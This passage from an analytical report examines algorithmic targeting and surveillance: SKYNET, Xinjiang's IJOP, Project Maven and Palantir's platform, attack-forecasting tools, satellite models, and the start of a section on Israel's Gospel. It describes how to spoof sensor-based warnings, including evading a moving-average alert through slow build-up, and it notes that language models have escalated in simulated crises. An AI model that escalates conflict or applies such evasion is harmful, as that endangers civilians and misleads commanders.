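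Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so even a correct match would not have settled whether an attack was lawful. A civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. That depends largely on what the person does, but metadata mostly shows whom they know and where they go.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual at the time rejected any such legal presumption and left commanders to decide in good faith based on the information they had. Their decisions therefore depended heavily on the quality of that information. An article in Just Security raised the concern that agencies were investing far more in finding targets than in verifying who was a civilian.

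### Detention in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a policing system in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It follows much of the targeting cycle, with detention in place of a strike. It combines reports from many sensors, picks out individuals and sends their names to officials, who decide what to do about each person. Its supplier is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 CETC announced a contract to predict terrorism by collating data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging anything unusual.

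Most of what outsiders know about the IJOP comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to access the platform, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. They could read the code and recreate many of the screens, but they had no password and did not connect to the central servers. The report is therefore much more reliable on what the app prompts officials to do than on how the central system analyses its data.

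The system collects data from surveillance cameras, some with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of phones and computers. Checkpoints and petrol stations provide data on the movements of people and cars. The system also uses data on electricity use and parcel deliveries, and officials add details from home visits, including a person's height and blood type. It links the information to each person's national identity number.

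The app directs officials to investigate someone who uses more electricity than normal, leaves their registered area without permission, or drives a car registered to another person. It lists 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to consist of simple if-then rules, and doubted that it was as sophisticated as officials claimed.

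Analysts could at least measure SKYNET's errors against known couriers. A rule that flags borrowed cars can identify every one correctly and still provide no evidence about violence. Better sensors would not fix this, because the problem is the choice of what to flag.

When a checkpoint recognises a wanted person, the app's code gives three possible instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. One man released from police detention later set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre, and the police advised him to avoid public places. In 2018 interviewees told Human Rights Watch that the authorities sent some flagged people to "political education" camps and held them indefinitely without charge or trial. The organisation cites credible estimates of up to a million people in such camps.

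A leaked spreadsheet names more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) concludes that the IJOP had apparently flagged them. One woman's entry gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason and records four calls from a foreign number, timed to the second. Researchers called the number and reached her sister. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people listed, but accused none of them of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

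Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and two outside experts judged it authentic. The list covers only people officials detained, so it cannot show how many others the system flagged and officials cleared.

An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 how people checked the software's suggestions. At first, if an evaluator marked someone as suspicious, the police and the village committee took that person into custody. Arrest quotas later led officials to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. After that, evaluators exhausted by the number of checks asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine.

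China's government says its surveillance in Xinjiang protects against separatism, terrorism and extremism, and officials say their systems target criminals "with precision". Deadly attacks had taken place in the region, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In a white paper of March 2019, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Human Rights Watch says this figure doesn't show how many people were violent, because Chinese law defines terrorism too broadly, and that tight state control over information makes accounts of attacks hard to verify. CETC had not answered Human Rights Watch's letter about the system when the organisation published its report.

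## 2017 to 2026: Project Maven, from labelling drone video to a targeting platform

By 2017 American drones over Asia and the Middle East were recording more video than analysts could watch. The podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Satellites produce even more imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

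In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven, an effort to find objects in drone video automatically. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, ran it until late 2021. The publicly stated aim was to save analysts' time. But the journalist Katrina Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects (Manson, 2026).

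### How a detector learns to find a truck

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it, for example as "truck" or "person". *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. During training, a neural network (a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers) produces its own boxes, labels and scores for each image. The training program measures how far these are from the human versions and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, engineers test the network on images it was not trained on.

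A common test counts a detection as correct if the label is right and the detector's box overlaps the analyst's box enough. The usual measure of overlap divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 10 metres square and drawn around the same truck, but the detector's is three metres too far east. The boxes share 70 square metres and cover 130, which gives 0.54 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If the detector's box is four metres too far east, the result is 0.43 and the detection fails.

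A detector produces many low-confidence guesses, so engineers set a confidence threshold and the software hides every box that scores below it. As in the search for al-Qaeda couriers, a higher threshold means fewer false positives but more misses. The table shows hypothetical results for one detector on a day of video containing 100 trucks.

| Threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False positives | Share of boxes that are correct |
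|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 210 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 15 | 79% |

An accuracy figure for a detector therefore means little without the threshold and an explanation of what was counted, as two early reports about Maven show. Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from small ScanEagle drones. After a week it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when special operations troops tried it in Somalia. The two figures come from different places and may not measure the same thing, but both could be true of one detector. The detector in the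 middle row of the table, for example, finds 80% of the trucks, and 60% of its boxes are wrong.

The troops in Somalia also complained that the software's markings flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the podcast *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this happened because the early algorithms examined each video frame separately. If a detector finds a truck in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box disappears from six frames every second. The operators found the flickering so distracting that they stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to help them adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the algorithms detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

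### Snow, jungle and camouflage

A detector trained to find trucks learns any pattern that separates them from their surroundings in the training images. If most of the images come from deserts, it may rely on a dark shape against pale ground, a contrast that disappears when snow covers both the truck and the field. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Camouflage exploits the same weakness. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

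The detector's confidence scores may not reveal the problem. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence score was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data.

Engineers can retrain a detector on images from the new environment. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American troops gathered more satellite images and called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, sometimes retraining them overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers on an exercise who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Errors are easier to find on an exercise because the organisers know where the practice targets are.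 In a war, someone who checks the boxes a detector draws around objects may find false positives, but checking them won't reveal any trucks it missed.

In the most widely quoted figures, Maven is about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times, which was still quoting these figures in 2026, attributes them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. CSIS's 2026 overview contains no newer ones. Maven's current models may be much better, since engineers have had more than two years to retrain them.

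These figures were incomplete even in 2024. Military Times does not explain whether 60% was the share of objects Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and it gives no false-positive rate. The figures also compare Maven with analysts, but the Pentagon intends analysts to use Maven. People and software miss different things, as they did in the Somalia raid, so an analyst using Maven could do better than either alone. The analyst could also do worse than before by accepting wrong labels. Finding out would require testing analysts with and without the software.

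### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google supplied some of Maven's first algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested against working on "the business of war", and Google decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. It also promised not to use AI for weapons, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. Another company then maintained Google's algorithms for Maven until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

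Cukor had also wanted Google to build a "Google Earth for war", a map on which a user could click a dot and get the coordinates of a target. He turned to Palantir, which he knew from Afghanistan, and its prototype beat those of several competitors. Some people accused him of favouring the company, which he disputes. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see and act on the detection models' results. "Maven" refers to the wider programme, which includes both the models and the platform.

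The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. In 2022 the corps used the platform to find Russian forces and pass their locations to Ukraine. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" to avoid appearing to choose targets in a war they had not joined.

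### The platform, layer by layer

*Data feeds.* US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to the platform by 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly. Manson reports more than 150 feeds and says that over fifty companies have worked on the system. The feeds include drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. In Ukraine they also included social media, so someone who posted a video of a missile explosion could trigger an alert. The number of feeds doesn't indicate their quality, because a target database that nobody has updated for ten years counts as one feed, just as a live radar does.

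*A shared map and object records.* Analysts used to consult several systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, though this sounds more like an impression than a measurement. The platform converts the feeds to a common format and shows them on one map. A vehicle can then have a single record with its position, its type and the reports that mention it. A person or a program still has to decide which reports are about the same vehicle, a problem the crew of the Vincennes failed to solve. Users see only what their role and security clearance allow, which also lets American commanders share part of the information with allies.

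Maven's computer-vision models search images and live video and mark what they detect with yellow boxes on the screen. Users can confirm or correct the labels. Since late 2024, Palantir has also supplied language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, that can search for patterns across thousands of detections.

When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the criteria. These criteria help a commander decide how to attack a target but not whether to attack it.

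*Approval.* The request then moves through the chain of command. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the first steps in March 2026 with the words "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A former senior defence official dismissed the demonstration as an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show everything the platform does. According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, the platform's developers identified six points in their decision cycle at which a person took part. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

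Users can send the strike order from the same screen, watch the result through the sensor feeds and store the damage assessment. Stanley said this work had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

### What can be automated after approval

Once a person has approved a target, software can already carry out most of the remaining steps. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publication Janes, describes trials in which a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed on the data by phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

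Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system could adapt to however far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. The degree of automation therefore depends more on a customer's policy and settings than on the software. Janes also understood that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. All of this comes from conversations with Palantir's representatives, who have a product to sell, and a successful trial does not show how often armed forces work this way.

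Automatic transmission prevents errors in retyping coordinates, but it also removes people who might have noticed other mistakes. An operator copying a position into a third system could see that it lay inside a village. Without that step, the only chances to catch such a mistake may be when someone approves the strike and when the pilot releases the weapon, and a pilot many kilometres away may know nothing about the target except what is in the message.

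### Twenty people and a thousand decisions an hour

Supporters of Maven often cite its speed. Some of the claims are only about volume, including one from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, reported in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Whitworth was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven starting in 2022. None of the four claims in the table comes with an error rate.

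| Claim | Who made it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff | Probasco, after interviews with the 18th Airborne Corps and contractors | Performance in exercises |
| 1,000 targeting decisions an hour | Army leaders, according to Probasco | A goal |
| From under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 with language models | An unnamed NGA official, according to Manson | How many targets US forces could hit |
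| 40% more imagery sorted in a year | Whitworth, according to Defense Daily | Volume of images |

The most striking claim is that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2,000-person cell in Iraq with 20 people. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, so the claim is better supported than a sales pitch. But she does not define "performance", and the people who described it had helped to build the system. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, with an enemy who hid and civilians nearby, whereas the corps fired at practice targets. The staff counts may also cover different work. The 20 excludes engineers at the 21 or more companies that supplied software and AI, while the 2,000 may include people who gathered data that Maven's feeds now deliver. A large saving in labour is plausible, since so much of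 the old work was copying and searching, but no one has demonstrated a hundredfold saving at equal quality.

The 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour that Army leaders hoped for would include decisions to dismiss a target, so the figure does not mean 1,000 strikes. A cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, if nobody did anything else. If an analyst and a commander both had to look at every case, they would have 36 seconds each. That may be enough time to reject a haystack that software has marked by mistake, but it is hardly enough to check whether anyone lives in a building.

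According to records from the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on 267 points of interest with Maven's help on its busiest day, or about 11 an hour, which is far below the goal. The comparison is rough because the corps presumably discarded many other detections first and the system was younger then, so the gap doesn't prove that the goal is impossible.

The NGA official's numbers describe how many targets US forces could hit, which also depends on their supply of aircraft and missiles. CSIS treats the first tenfold increase as confirmed by the war against Iran, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Manson, who reported the official's claim, told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

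CSIS also says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no measurements of either. The error rate matters more as the number of strikes grows. If a force struck 100 targets a day and 4% were mistakes, it would make four mistaken strikes a day. If software cut the error rate to 1% but raised the number of strikes to 5,000 a day, there would be 50 mistaken strikes a day.

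The NGA has also planned to take analysts out of some of its reporting. In September 2025 its director said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, written with the help of language models. This forecast does not establish that any such reports have been sent. An intelligence report is not an order to strike, and removing analysts may do little harm for routine counts of ships in a harbour. But a commander could count the same evidence twice by treating a report as confirmation of a yellow box when software wrote the report from the same detection.

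### NATO's purchase and a permanent place in the budget

NATO finalised its purchase of a version called MSS NATO in March 2025. Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*, reports that it was already running at the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands, and that NATO was extending it to all its operational headquarters. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander at Norfolk, said in March 2026 that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". According to Manson, ten NATO members were also seeking it for their own forces by October 2025.

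Every American combatant command now uses the platform, but the number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, extrapolating from more than 20,000 in May 2025 using a claim by Palantir, the vendor, that the number doubles every six months. Journalists reported a much lower figure in March 2026, close to 25,000 American personnel.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's budget and no longer depends on temporary funding arrangements. The NGA's part of Maven had gained this status in 2023. Feinberg's memo also moved responsibility for the platform from the NGA to Stanley's office, and moved its contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that the timetable felt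 "aggressive" for a programme that had grown so fast, though she thought it was growing because people liked it.

The Pentagon signed its first five-year contract for the platform in May 2024, for up to $480 million, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, it requested a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform. Project Maven's total budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the project has for years been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests.

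Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but according to heise's *Palantir*, Stanley said that developers should aim for an 80% success rate at first, let soldiers try the system in the field, and improve it from their complaints. Cukor worked in much the same way and argued that troops would learn to trust AI only by using it before it was ready. Soldiers can catch and report failures when a tool sorts images, but when the same tool nominates targets, some failures may be discovered only after a strike.

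## 2019 to 2026: Forecasting an adversary's next move

Maven's detectors label objects that a camera has already recorded. Since 2019, American forces have also tried software that estimates what an adversary will do next, so that a commander can reinforce a town or move ships in time. This software is harder to test than a detector because a commander may act on a forecast and change the outcome before anyone can check whether the forecast was right.

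### Raven Sentry

As American troops prepared to leave Afghanistan, they lost many of the patrols and informants that had warned them of attacks. In 2019 intelligence officers there began work on Raven Sentry, a model that forecast insurgent attacks. Thomas Spahr, a former chief of staff of the NATO mission's intelligence directorate, describes the model in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army War College journal Parameters.

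The model learned from unclassified records of earlier attacks. Its inputs included weather, calendar events, news reports, social media posts, commercial satellite images, and activity around mosques, religious schools and places where insurgents had gathered before. The Economist's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (2024) reports that attacks were more likely when it was warmer than 4°C, when it was not raining and when less than 30% of the moon was lit. These conditions often hold across a whole province, so they are more useful for predicting when an attack will happen than where.

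Analysts used a warning as a reason to examine an area more closely with other intelligence sources. By October 2020 the model was about 70% accurate. Spahr considered it similar in accuracy to human analysts but much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, so it had less than a year to build a record at that level of accuracy. Spahr had inside knowledge of the work but was not an independent evaluator.

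According to The Economist, the 70% figure is how often an attack followed when the model gave it the highest probability, 80 to 90%. The figure does not show how many attacks came without a warning that strong.

### How to score a forecast

If a model covers 100 districts for 100 days and attacks occur on 500 of those 10,000 district-days, a forecaster who always predicts "no attack" will be right 95% of the time but never warn anyone. The table compares this forecaster with two invented models.

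| Forecaster | Warnings | Attacks warned of | False alarms | Attacks missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 95% |
| Rarely warns | 10 | 7 | 3 | 493 | 95% |
| Often warns | 1,000 | 350 | 650 | 150 | 92% |

The developers of either model could advertise a figure of 70%. For the model that rarely warns, this is the share of warnings that come true, and for the model that often warns, it is the share of attacks caught. The model that often warns has the lowest accuracy of the three, but it is the only useful one if the aim is to protect most of the districts. Its 650 false alarms may be tolerable if each takes an analyst ten minutes to check with a satellite image, but not if each leads to a raid.

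Attacks tend to cluster, so a fair test compares the model with a simple rule, such as warning of an attack wherever there was one last week. If the rule predicts attacks as well as the model does, the satellite images and social media posts have not improved the forecast.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. According to The Economist, Raven Sentry was overconfident, because attacks followed only 70% of the warnings it rated at 80 to 90%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of warnings. If there were only 20, and a perfectly calibrated model gave each a probability of 85%, 14 or fewer would still come true about one time in 15. With 200 warnings, the same shortfall would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

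A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless for deciding where to send a patrol. If attacks occur on 5% of district-days, a forecaster can achieve perfect calibration by giving every district a 5% chance every day. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell dangerous days from quiet ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with an attack counted as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower is better. The constant 5% forecast scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Suppose the model that often warns gives a probability of 35% on the 1,000 district-days it flags and 1.7% on the rest, and attacks occur at those rates. It scores about 0.0375, which is roughly a fifth better.

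Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. A warning one hour ahead may let guards take cover but won't let a reserve company drive in from the next province. Longer warnings are more useful, but vague ones are easier to get right. Suppose each district has a 5% chance of attack every day, independent of other days. The chance of at least one attack in 24 days is then 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. In this invented example, anyone could match Raven Sentry's figure by always predicting an attack within 24 days. A success rate therefore means little unless the forecaster fixed the place and time window beforehand.

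### Counting cars in July 2021

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) applied the idea of early warning to rival states. General Glen VanHerck started them while he headed US Northern Command and NORAD, the American-Canadian air defence command. The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and involved all 11 American combatant commands. Its scenario involved a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021).

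VanHerck described the software to reporters two weeks later (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). The experiment drew on satellites, radars, undersea sensors and other military sensors around the world, as well as commercially available information and cyber and other intelligence. The software used machine learning to calculate, for example, the average number of cars in a car park near a competitor's site. If the number changed by more than a set amount, it alerted staff to take a closer look, perhaps with a satellite. VanHerck said this had been going on for over a year, and he doubted any of the technology was new, since Amazon and Google already pooled data in this way.

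His most quoted claim was about lead time: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." But his explanation mixed faster analysis with forecasting. He said analysts had sometimes taken days to get to an image, whereas software could examine it within minutes. If a satellite photographs a full car park on Monday and an analyst opens the picture on Friday, software that counts the cars on Monday gives the commander the information four days earlier without forecasting anything. A forecast requires someone to infer from the cars that, say, a fleet will sail the following week.

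VanHerck spoke in the same sentence of counting cars and parked aircraft and of telling whether a submarine was about to leave or a missile was about to be launched. A count is easy to check, but evaluators need many past cases to test a launch forecast, including those in which the same preparations ended without a launch.

The experiment showed that the commands could share data and work from the same display, and that software could flag changes in the data. VanHerck didn't tell reporters how many alerts the software produced or how many were false, and he gave no example of a real move by an adversary that it had foreseen. Such records may exist, since much of the experiment was classified, but the public has only his word that the software can give days of warning. Success in an exercise scenario would be weak evidence for that claim, because the people who write the scenario decide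 which signs will precede the crisis.

He also reported that software now examined all the raw data from the radars of the North Warning System, which covers the northern approaches to North America. About 98% of that data had previously gone unanalysed. The extra data could yield more false alarms as well as more genuine detections.

The Pentagon's AI office took over the experiments and relaunched them in January 2023 as a series held every 90 days, according to MeriTalk. By May 2025 it had finished the thirteenth and left some of its data-sharing equipment in the Pacific for operational use, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the wider effort to connect American forces. In GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, officials call the experiments generally successful, citing a tenfold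 rise in the number of targets that Central Command could identify and act on in a day, and quicker checks on whether supplies could support a plan. Neither result shows whether warnings came true. The auditors found that experimenters had not shared their lessons widely and that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told them that the original ambition of connecting every sensor to every shooter now looked unrealistic.

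### When a warning changes the outcome

If a model warns of an attack on a district centre and the garrison doubles its guard, but no attack comes, the garrison's log won't show why. The insurgents may have seen the guards and gone home, attacked another town, or postponed the attack by a month, or they may never have planned one.

Responding to a correct warning can prevent the attack and make the warning look false. Suppose an attack would follow 70 of 100 warnings if nobody responded, and extra guards deter 40 of those attacks. The log will show 30 attacks and 70 false alarms. If engineers retrain the model on this log, it will learn that the warning signs are mostly harmless and give lower probabilities. Commanders will then send fewer guards, and some attacks that the extra guards would have deterred will go ahead.

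Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look good. A patrol sent to a quiet district because of a warning may come under fire there, and the records will then show an attack where the model predicted one. Analysts who search a flagged district will also find more weapons there than in districts that nobody searched.

The cleanest test of a forecasting model is to run it for some months without showing commanders its warnings, then compare the warnings with events. Another is to respond to a random half of the warnings, which would show both how often the model is right and how much the response helps. Few officers would agree to leave people unprotected for an experiment. Commanders already leave some warnings unanswered because they lack reserves, but they tend to ignore the ones they find least convincing, so comparing answered and unanswered warnings gives a biased result. Captured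 plans or intercepted orders can show that an attack was cancelled, but only in a few cases.

Between states, a response can provoke the move it was meant to prevent. At the 2021 briefing, a reporter asked VanHerck whether his software might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, with officers interpreting a mass of data to fit what they already feared. He thought the reverse was true, arguing that early information lets leaders pick up the phone or position forces before a crisis grows, when late information would force them to react in a hurry. He added that people still made all the decisions.

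VanHerck's argument about time is sound if the warning is correct. If the warning is false and the United States moves ships in response, the other side may put its own forces on alert. The car parks near its bases then fill up, and the software flags the change. An analyst who does not know that the American ships caused it will take the new warning as confirmation of the first. Keeping people in charge does not prevent this, because they may share the assumption that produced the mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

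### Feeding the model false signs

An adversary who knows or guesses which signs the software watches for can fake them. It is easy to fill a car park, leave trucks at an old staging area or post rumours on social media. A few staged alarms could draw reserves to the wrong place, and many could teach analysts to ignore alerts. Spahr expected adversaries to learn how to trick AI systems with corrupted data. Raven Sentry was easier to build because it relied on unclassified data, but the Taliban could alter some of that data.

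A state may be able to hide a real build-up from an alert based on averages simply by growing its forces slowly. Suppose the software compares this week's car count at a garrison with the average of the previous 12 weeks and triggers an alert at 50% above it. If the count grows by 5% a week, it will double in about 14 weeks but never be more than about 35% above the moving average. A fixed baseline would catch the growth, but it would also trigger alerts for civilian growth such as new housing estates. Analysts can compare signs that are hard to fake together, such as fuel deliveries, radio traffic and leave cancellations, although a determined state can stage several at once.

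### Software that chooses the pressure

Predicting what an adversary will do does not show how to stop it. In the last stage of the 2021 experiment, staff used a tool called Matchmaker to produce options for "machine-enabled crisis deterrence", according to Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. VanHerck explained that a database could hold the readiness, availability and capability of ships and aircraft, so planners would know immediately whether an option was open to them. He told Breaking Defense that such tools could help to avoid war as well as win it. A database can show whether a destroyer is ready to sail for a strait, but whether the other government will back down when the ship arrives depends on that government's aims and fears, which sensors do not record.

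The Pentagon returned to the subject in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a memo issued under its new name, the Department of War (2026). One of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" is Project Grant, listed under intelligence. The memo's only sentence on the project is a promise to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo does not identify the adversary, the data, the kind of model or the forms of pressure. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, summarises the project in nearly the same words.

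The sentence could describe software that recommends coercive actions, such as patrols or blockades, and measures the reaction, but it could also describe a wargame or a tool that tracks how a rival responds to exercises. "Interpretable results" could mean that people can follow the model's reasoning or tell whether the pressure worked. The memo is therefore not evidence that an AI system selects deterrent pressure.

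All seven projects had to give a first demonstration within six months, by early July 2026, and report progress monthly. The memo also directed the Pentagon's AI office to develop measures of how quickly the projects deploy and operate. Speed is easy to measure, but a team could meet every deadline with a tool whose advice makes a crisis worse. The memo said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the memo as the third such strategy in four years.

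Success is much harder to measure in deterrence than in forecasting attacks. Suppose a country sends warships in 20 crises and 18 end peacefully. If 17 would have ended peacefully anyway, the ships prevented one attack, but if all 20 would have, they provoked two. Nobody can rerun the crises without the ships to find out. A model could learn from thousands of district-days in Afghanistan, but there have been few crises between nuclear powers, and no two were alike. Developers may try to make up for the lack of data with simulations, but these rely on someone's assumptions about how leaders behave, and language models have escalated in simulated crises.

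### Models trained on satellite archives

Satellite archives contain far more data than records of past crises do. NASA's archive of Earth science data held 178.7 petabytes in fiscal year 2025 and grew by about 160 terabytes a day, according to *Earth Embeddings* (2026). Expert labels for such data are scarce and expensive, as *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so developers use self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers used for training come from the data itself. In one common method, the training program hides part of an image and the model learns to fill it in. This produces a foundation model, which engineers can adapt to many tasks with relatively few labelled examples.

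One such model, OlmoEarth, learns from several kinds of satellite data taken over time. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared it with 12 other foundation models and reported state-of-the-art results on a range of research benchmarks and practical tasks. They released its code, training data and weights, and offer non-profit organisations a platform built on it. Models like this fit the phrase "trained on global sensor data" better than most, but they learn from images and measurements of the Earth's surface, not from intercepted calls or government decisions.

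A foundation model represents a patch of land as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar places get similar lists. An analyst could compare a valley's embeddings from March and April, and investigate if they differ more than usual. The difference could be caused by new barracks, but also by snow. These models' test scores can also be misleadingly high, because neighbouring patches of land resemble each other. A model trained on one field and tested on the next may score well but do poorly on another continent.

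Some researchers have also forecast future images, though most of this work concerns physical change. In the EarthNet2021 benchmark, for example, models predict images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites using earlier images and the coming weather. Weather data can help predict how green a field will be, but not whether an army will cross it. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are also 10 metres across, so a large truck would be only about one pixel long.

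Newer generative models produce forecasts that look like real photographs. *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (2026) found that such images can hide large errors, which become apparent when the forecasts are converted into embeddings. This is worrying for military use because a sharp picture of six ships in a harbour may persuade a commander that the count is reliable, whereas a blurred one at least looks uncertain.

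Clouds can also block a satellite's view. *From Surface Forecasting to Observability Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether the next satellite image will be usable and when a clear view will return, but not what the image will show. These predictions are valuable for a warning system because a week without alerts may mean either that nothing moved or that the satellite saw only cloud.

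## 2021 to 2025: Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

The Israeli military had years of surveillance data on the phones, contacts and movements of people in Gaza, and it used software to find targets in that data. On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day.

Most public knowledge of the software comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for a November 2023 report on a system called the Gospel, and six intelligence officers for an April 2024 report on another, Lavender. All spoke anonymously, and the military denies much of what they said.

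### The Gospel: buildings and structures

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, says these include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". According to intelligence officers, power targets are high-rises and public buildings that Israel attacked to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Human Rights Watch infers that the Gospel probably uses the same kind of machine learning as Lavender, but little is known about how it works.

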